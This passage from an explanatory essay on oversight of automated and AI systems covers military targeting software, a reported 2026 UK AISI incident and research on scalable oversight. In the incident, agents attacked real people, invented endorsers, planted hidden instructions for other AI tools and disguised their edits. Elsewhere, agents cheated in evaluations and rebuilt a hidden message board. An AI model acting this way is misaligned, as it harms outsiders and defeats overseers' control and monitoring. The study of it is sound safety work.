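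American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery".

Palantir's statement and the reports of outdated intelligence could both be true. Software can work as its designers intended and still put a school on a target list because the record it processed was old. Whether that counts as a software fault depends partly on what the screen showed. If the screen showed the old record without its date, the design made the mistake harder to catch.

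There is little evidence about human approval of the strike on the school. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His remark about the final decision describes how the process is supposed to work, but it doesn't establish who approved this strike, what that person saw, or whether they could have found out what the building was.

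Each of the three reported causes would be a failure of a different safeguard. Outdated intelligence would mean that the check before the strike was missing or used the same old information. Too much reliance on AI would be a failure of detection, like those in the experiments on automation bias. Ignored warnings would be worse in one respect, because somebody had detected the problem and the strike still went ahead. If the warnings reached an officer who could have cancelled the strike, that officer had control and didn't use it, while an analyst without that authority had only oversight. The Pentagon's findings would be most useful if they established who received the warnings and the date of the last intelligence on the building.

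### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on Lavender, a system Israel used in its war in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

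According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone. Every target needed approval, but the check caught almost none of the most likely mistakes.

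The Israeli army disputed the account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for comparing intelligence sources. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The part about rules is consistent with the officers' account, since an army can require an independent examination that its staff then skip. But the officers described software that rated people and produced names, which conflicts with the part about the database. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. Several officers gave the same specific account, but they are anonymous and may not have seen how every unit worked. Their account supports the claim that some reviewers took about 20 seconds, but it does not show that every strike in Gaza was reviewed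 that quickly.

Twenty seconds can be enough for an officer to confirm that a tank followed by a drone is still on an empty road. It is too short to establish that a named man belongs to an armed group, because somebody has to examine where that claim came from. A brief final check might have been enough if analysts had already done this for each name. According to the officers, however, the earlier check covered only a sample, which gave an estimate of how often the list was wrong without showing which names were wrong.

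### When an early decision limits a later strike

Early prohibitions are more dependable than early approvals. If a commander rules out attacks beyond a river and the weapon enforces that boundary, the decision holds even when everyone is tired or mistaken. If she approves a list of 1,000 targets, she permits 1,000 strikes, and later checks have to catch any problems with them.

Prohibitions and permissions also carry different risks when they go out of date. A former school may stay on the no-strike list after an army moves in, which can lead to soldiers' deaths but spares civilians. If a barracks becomes a school, a strike based on an old permission could kill civilians. A force could reduce this risk by letting approvals expire. A target folder without a recent image would go back to the board, and the software would block the target until somebody renewed the approval. Renewals would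 take up analysts' time and sometimes let a real target escape, but the delay should seldom matter for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

Responsibility can also make officers more careful before a strike, because they expect to answer for their decisions. But telling people that they were accountable had no clear effect in the experiments with pilots and recruiters, and being careful does not help someone who has been given the wrong facts. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that the person to whom a decision is traced understood what the system could do, and did not merely sign off.

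Suppose an officer must decide whether to approve a strike based on an undated photograph that is five years old, with a few hundred other folders waiting for review. The officer has the authority to refuse but sees no reason to. If the building has since become a school, the officer's approval will not protect anyone inside, though it will let investigators identify who approved the strike.

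## Agents caught by later monitoring: the UK test incident of July 2026

A decision can go out of date when the system it covers becomes more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used to allow open internet access in hacking tests because its staff had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. In July 2026, agents used this access against real people and organisations. AISI learned of it more than two days later from a general security alarm and stopped every run within an hour.

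### What the agents did

The test took place on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff compared a new range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. Between Saturday 25 July and Tuesday 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

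Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic counts nine affected runs out of the model's 43, or about one in five, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so the number of affected runs is a better measure of how often agents left the test's scope than the number of actions.

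In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code, sent harmful files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

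AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It could not say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and it warned against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. Staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

### A decision made for weaker models

Human involvement came first, and the way staff set up the test shaped what followed. They allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

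Staff also made a mistake in some of the prompts, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. That mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went outside the scope.

AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgment about internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported in a post that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much milder than deceiving a stranger, so staff could reasonably have failed to predict what came next. But the cheating was evidence that models were not completing tasks in the intended way, and a good reason to check what else they could reach.

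The institute did set one strong limit by running the agents in virtual machines sealed off from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. This protected AISI but not anyone on the internet. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but given the missing filters, he found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

AISI's researchers later tested whether clearer instructions would have been enough (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added information to it, and let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection.

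Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample when the researchers made 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore helped a great deal, but it did not stop every attack, as an enforced limit would. The researchers note that such instructions would usually appear in the original prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably.

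As the researchers added more information, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would cause real harm. This gap between answers and behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models. Still, an organisation shouldn't rely on asking a model whether it understands the rules before letting it work unsupervised.

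Outside experts disagreed about what mattered most. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents at several developers have repeatedly chosen routes that nobody authorised. AISI's later experiments support Hobbhahn's concern, since the model kept attacking after the researchers removed much of the ambiguity. But Mitchell is right that the same model could not have contacted anybody without open internet access.

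### More than two days unnoticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models, and isolated the affected machines.

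That response was fast, but it came at least 48 hours after the first unsanctioned action. Nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed, so even an instant response to the alert would have shortened the whole episode by only about 2%. AISI had general monitoring for unusual traffic but no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The alarm also depended partly on luck. The agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosts the project. Without those restrictions, it might have kept using an ordinary connection, which a general monitor would have been less likely to flag. So a limit set in advance by another organisation helped reveal the activity, even though the agent got past it.

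Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent test incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

Unlike the deletion at PocketOS, much of this activity was slow enough for a person to interrupt. The technical report's timeline of the main run, which Willison describes, covers 34.5 hours. The agent could write a message in seconds but then had to wait for people to read it and be persuaded. If a monitor had alerted someone in the first hour, there could have been plenty of time to end the run before anyone approved the code, though this would not have recalled messages already sent.

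The alert led staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert analysis, and found that ten had gone beyond the test. The review could cover every run because the institute had kept its own records. An investigator who relied on the public posts would have seen a history that the agent had edited.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI could end a run at any time, so it had control over the agents as a whole. But no one at the institute had to approve individual actions, and nobody stopped a run until the alarm went off. The code change needed approval from outside the institute. One of the project's human maintainers had to accept any change before it could enter the project, and the maintainer refused this one.

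AISI attributes the outcome to good security practice, human judgment and caution about AI-generated code, and credits a human reviewer with catching the change. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Willison describes the technical report's diagram as including an outsider's public warning that the change contained malware. If the maintainer relied on that warning, the outsider detected the problem and the maintainer exercised control.

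We can only infer why this gate held when Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands put to them. The maintainer probably had little to lose by waiting, whereas each prompt interrupted a task the tester had to finish. The request came from a stranger, and the maintainer had no stake in the agent's goal. Baum and Laux's point about critical distance also applies, since the maintainer had no part in producing the code.

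The agent insisted that its change neither downloaded nor ran anything, but the maintainer, like anyone else, could also check this by reading the code. Because the proposal was public, one suspicious person could alert everyone else, whereas a developer who approves commands alone has no such help.

The agent tried to exploit this openness by posting an endorsement from a second invented person. Two opinions are worth more than one only if they are independent, as the matching radar reports before the F/A-18 shootdown showed. A project that counted approvals from unknown accounts could have let the agent outvote its reviewer. Here a maintainer had to approve the code, so the false endorsement could only add pressure.

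The maintainer's single refusal doesn't establish a detection rate, and only the code change needed the maintainer's approval. The agent's messages, files and invented accounts reached people without it. When the suspicious outsider tested the code, the agent briefly gained access to the environment where the code was running. The outsider's decision to isolate the code contained the damage, which the maintainer's refusal could not have done.

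AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because safety depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It thought such vigilance would not reliably stop a more capable agent. It therefore did not present the outcome as proof that its arrangements worked.

### What the institute changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made all three changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. The last column below is an inference from the facts of the incident.

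| Change | Property | What it could have changed in July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tighter network controls, with internet access only where staff can justify it | Control, through a limit set in advance | Stopped agents from contacting outsiders, if the rules allowed downloads but blocked posts and messages |
| Monitoring during each run that can flag or block actions | Oversight when it flags, control when it blocks | Shortened the delay from days to minutes, if it recognised the behaviour |
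| Redesigned tests, including checks that agents can solve them as intended | Involvement at the design stage | Removed one reason for leaving the scope, though not the only one |

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. These controls still need careful design, because a site that hosts useful tools may also host real people's projects, and a rule allowing the whole site would not have protected the maintainer. AISI (2026) later set a standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

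AISI also intended from the beginning to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in their follow-up that AISI was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR for the review. An outside reviewer is especially useful here because AISI was investigating its own decisions and Anthropic was assessing its own model.

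### How far monitoring can be trusted

Purpose-built monitoring would have been clearly better than none, but a monitor can still miss important behaviour in a run it covers. Before AISI's incident, Anthropic had found four incidents of its own. Anthropic explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Citing Anthropic's analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in its incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made the behaviour seem justified.

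AISI's researchers found many such faulty justifications in their own experiments. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human developer who uses a coding assistant would have the same file, so it doesn't show whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. A monitor that accepts the model's conclusion will treat the agent's attack as one on a simulated target, which the test permits.

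A monitor that searched for admissions of harm would miss many attacks. Among the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor therefore has to judge the action against independent facts, such as whether the target address belongs to the test network. Claude Code's automated check avoids part of this difficulty by not reading the agent's explanations.

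Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's wider safeguards and separates monitoring after the fact from "blocking interventions", such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers don't intend, was low as of July. It is less confident about some safeguards, which it considers "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has a pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered.

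METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

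If the risk is low mainly because models cannot yet do enough damage, the conclusion that it is low will weaken as models improve, even if the monitoring stays the same. AISI's decision about internet access had this flaw. A company that relies on limited capability should reassess the risk with each stronger model before giving it the access its predecessor had.

The review is good evidence that Anthropic's case had gaps, but it did not test the monitors. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Even so, outsiders would learn more from an evaluator who could plant bad actions in the monitored work and publish the detection rate without asking permission.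 METR expects different terms in future.

Agents can also weaken monitoring by leaving things out of their reports. Mitchell and colleagues noted that these reports can conceal failures, and an agent might also omit an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report can mislead a reviewer as badly as a deceptive one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose the company asks its tidying agent to compare each old draft with a backup before deleting it. The agent cannot find the backup folder, deletes the drafts anyway, and truthfully reports that it has finished tidying. The log reader will catch the problem only if the server's record lists the failed search and he reads that record instead of the agent's summary.

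A new model could behave better than its predecessor but be worse at reporting what went wrong, so a company that relies on after-the-fact review needs to measure both its behavior and its reporting.

### What review can do once the action is over

The agents had already taken the 19 actions by the time AISI stopped the runs, but AISI could still repair some of the effects. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had interacted with. A user who learns that a helpful stranger was not a real person can stop trusting the stranger's files, but cannot recover the time spent on the exchange. Removing the agents' accounts also made a repeat less likely, because later agents had been reusing them.

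Review can help establish who should answer for an incident. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alarm, and attributed the incident partly to its own choices about access, instructions and monitoring. Martin argues that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks. In this case, responsibility belongs more naturally to those who set the conditions of the test than to the employee who was on duty when the alarm sounded.

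After one incident, an organisation can also search its records for others. Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. No team of people could have read that many transcripts. But rediscovering four known cases is a weak test, since a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude might also accept the kind of faulty justification that Mythos 5 produced.

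Removing the method the agents used is not enough to prevent a repeat; someone also has to keep monitoring after the fix. At a conference in August, OpenAI researchers described agents that had used an internal software store as a message board for weeks to share stolen access and divide up work. According to Scientific American, the company rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating.

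## Reviewing work the reviewer could not do: scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, usually helped by AI, judge AI work that they could not judge alone. With enough time and staff, people could have read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic had Claude review, but more time and staff don't help when reviewers would fail to recognise a mistake even after reading every line.

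Suppose a coding agent writes a program, in a 6,000-line change, to keep the newest version of each document on the shared drive and delete the rest. One part of the code reads the version numbers from the file names as text, and another part sorts them. Sorted as text, "10" comes before "9", just as "ba" comes before "c". When a document reaches its tenth version, the program deletes version 10 and keeps version 9. All the tests pass because no test document has more than nine versions. A manager who doesn't program could study the change for a month, miss the error, and approve it.

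### Debate, critique and smaller questions

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. In the manager's case, one AI would argue that the program is safe and the other that it will delete the wrong files. The second AI wins by finding the best evidence, so it should point to the sorting step and ask what happens to version 10. The manager can answer that question without reading the code, by running the program on a folder with ten versions of a document.

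The mathematical case for debate relies on narrowing a dispute in this way. Suppose one AI claims that a computation of a million steps gives a certain result, and another AI denies it. The first has to state the computation's result at the halfway point. If the second accepts it, the disagreement is in the later half; otherwise, it is in the earlier half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one, which the judge can check by hand.

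*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a judge can certify answers to any problem in PSPACE if longer problems get proportionately longer debates. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper argues, however, that a theory of scalable oversight has to put learning at its centre, and it does not treat this result as enough to conclude that people could supervise models that solve such problems.

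Critique is a simpler method in which one AI reads the work and writes down what is wrong with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws, in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code written by a model (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The critics also invented problems, which took up reviewers' time. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that the larger models' own work was harder to criticise.

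A reviewer can also break the task into smaller questions, such as whether the program finds every version, puts them in the right order, and deletes only the older ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how iterated amplification uses this idea in training, by combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard question. But a flaw can lie in how the parts fit together. The first part of the tidying program correctly reads text from a file name, and the second correctly sorts text. Two reviewers could each approve one part, and the program would still delete version 10. Somebody also has to check what each part assumes about the other.

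Even an unstructured conversation with an AI can help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering difficult questions did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working unaided.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for different answers and could quote the story. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% for AI judges who had neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

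Part of that gain came from the debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding, logic and image-based questions, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

Debate did better against a different baseline, consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. But experimenters often made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues point out that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant has to defend answers it would not have chosen.

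The manager's case falls between the two kinds of task. She has access to the code, but she cannot read its 6,000 lines, so they give her little evidence. A debater that directs her to the sorting step gives her information that she had access to but could not use. An expert programmer reviewing a 20-line change would probably gain less from a debater.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues used tasks where the judge could see everything. A stronger model solved each problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition left out the critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check.

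The researchers scored the judges on a scale that gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. The last column shows what changed when they added the critic.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
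| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The manager needs this kind of improvement because she loses files after a mistaken approval but only has to take a second look after a mistaken rejection.

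These pairings stood out because the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, mostly summarising the disagreement instead. Adding a critic can therefore reduce an AI judge's scrutiny, much as people sometimes follow a machine's advice without looking at the gauges.

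Further argument made almost no difference. Where the critic helped, judges who saw only its opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For a single verdict, one good critique can therefore replace a debate with less effort, at least on these tasks. The experiments did not test whether longer debates are more useful in training.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that improved were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. But a company can test for the same two conditions before it relies on a critic. It can give the critic and the judge work with known flaws, then measure whether the critic finds more of them and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

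### What people gain from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people as well as models, with 507 human participants across five experiments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject.

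Participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before it. Among participants who heard from a single adviser instead, the rate fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started below 50%, so people could have gained several points just by abandoning a false belief and guessing. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could be chance with only 80 or 90 people in each. The experiment is good evidence that a debate can weaken a false belief, but not that a non-expert who reads 600 words of argument can supervise an expert system.

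Combining judges' votes helped more. When the researchers pooled participants' votes and gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confident judgments were also more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with three-quarters of the most confident 27.6%. A company could accept only confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, although one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

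Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from a debate in which one side always argues for a falsehood.

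### Rating the overseer and the overseen

These experiments compare particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models play against each other in four games and rated them with the Elo system from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

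$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{overseen}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Each model got two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat while it is too weak to play, rise with general ability, and flatten again once it plays perfectly. Safety depends on whether the overseer's rating or the overseen system's rating rises faster with general ability.

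| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model deliberately hid | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

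Engels and colleagues calculated the figures in the last column rather than observing them directly in games. They assumed that people use nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 40% chance of supervising a much stronger model directly. If three smaller steps each succeed 80% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. More steps help in this example, but they found that a single step was best in games that strongly favour the overseen system. For each game, they used the number of steps that gave the overseer its best chance.

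Debate's success rate of 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. Elasky and colleagues mention that this is the highest rate of any game, but it doesn't show that debate is safer, since random play almost never wins the other games. In general, success became less likely as the gap grew, with debate levelling off near 50%.

Backdoor Code is the game most like the tidying program, though the tidying agent made an honest mistake. Stronger models won the game more often mainly because the faults they planted were more likely to work. Once a fault worked, stronger models were no better at getting it past the overseer. The faults were simpler than those in real software and often obvious to people.

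The ten-percent figures are too uncertain for a safety case because the models were following instructions to deceive, a vote on chat answers is a rough measure of ability, and real checks may fail together. The study's method is more useful. A developer could measure both lines for the kind of review it plans to use, and avoid relying on any review in which the overseen system improves faster than the overseer.

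### Research proposals with no answer key

Running a program shows whether it deletes the right file, but finding out whether a research proposal is worth pursuing takes months of work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals, in a field that companies hope to automate.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten people with between six months and four years of experience in the field to score them. Each person scored proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, and then revised the scores. Before discussion, experts' preferences matched those of other experts 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. The researchers then kept the 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at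 least two points higher out of five. They estimated that another expert would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time, and most others were close to 50%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. The human figure is also an estimate. On the 50 pairs where the researchers could compare experts in the usual way, agreement was 83%.

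Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Models therefore do not seem to gain this kind of judgment automatically as their general abilities improve.

Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, which the researchers had told judges not to do. This happened especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. Better instructions or training might fix both problems.

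A reader of the *TASTE* post on the online forum LessWrong objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the human experts, who had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. The labels also record preferences, not which research would succeed, so a model that disagreed with all ten experts could turn out to be right.

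Even so, the benchmark is a reason for caution about letting an AI approve another AI's research plans. It doesn't measure whether a model's comments would help a human expert decide. A model that judges proposals poorly overall can still point out that one misunderstands an earlier paper. In 9% of the disagreements between experts, one of them had not known about relevant earlier work.

### Is judging easier than producing?

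Optimists about scalable oversight rely on the fact that checking work can be easier than doing it. Completing a Sudoku can take an hour, for example, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. If most work is like this, a reviewer can supervise a system that is much better than she is at the task.

Every model that Elasky and colleagues tested as a solver scored higher when judging solutions (76% to 91%) than when solving problems (60% to 74%). The comparison overstates the advantage of judging, because a judge who guesses between "right" and "wrong" is correct about half of the time, whereas a solver who guesses is almost never correct. The advantage was present in all five pairings, but adding a critic improved the verdict in only three.

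The argument is stronger for rejecting work than for approving it, because one folder with ten versions proves that the tidying program is faulty, while no number of successful runs can rule out other faults. If a critic finds a flaw, the manager has something to test. If it finds nothing, she knows little more than she did before, like the students in the flight simulator whose aid stayed silent.

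An AI judge may also share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the agent makes 100 faulty changes, and the judge would normally recognise 90. If similar training data gave both models the same mistaken belief, and that belief causes half of the faults, the judge misses those 50 and catches 45 of the rest. Its detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, and asking six more copies of the same judge won't raise it.

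The experiments give this objection some support. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about the subject and let them deliberate in panels. Panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate during deliberation, while panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change the final accuracy. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, judges that benefited from a critic ended up about as accurate as the critic, so they probably missed many of the same errors. But the Opus pair gained the most from a critic even though both models came from the same company, so similar models can evidently still correct each other, and using more diverse models is a way to improve the results.

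Debate has a further problem if falsehoods are persuasive, because Irving and colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. When Carro and colleagues formed three-judge panels from copies of a single model, an outnumbered judge who was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered judge who was wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Some of this difference may reflect how firmly the model held the false belief it had been given, not the quality of the arguments. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, though the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges.

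A false argument can also be too tangled to refute. The halving procedure works only if the honest debater can identify which half contains the error. If it can determine that the conclusion is wrong but cannot locate the mistake, the judge sees a confident argument met by a vague objection. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a variant called prover-estimator debate to address this problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes their work as an analysis of the conditions under which such debates stay reliable, so the guarantee holds only under those conditions.

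The most practical reply to both objections is to have the debaters make claims that someone can check without trusting either of them. If the manager can run the program on ten files, she doesn't have to decide which AI sounds more honest. The reply is much weaker where no such test exists, as with research proposals. Human experts disagree about those, which suggests that nobody has a reliable way to check them.

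### Review in training, at the gate and afterwards

Most research on scalable oversight is about training. A judge scores a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. If the judge rewards flawed work, the model learns to produce more of it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a recursive version in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models and help train more capable ones.

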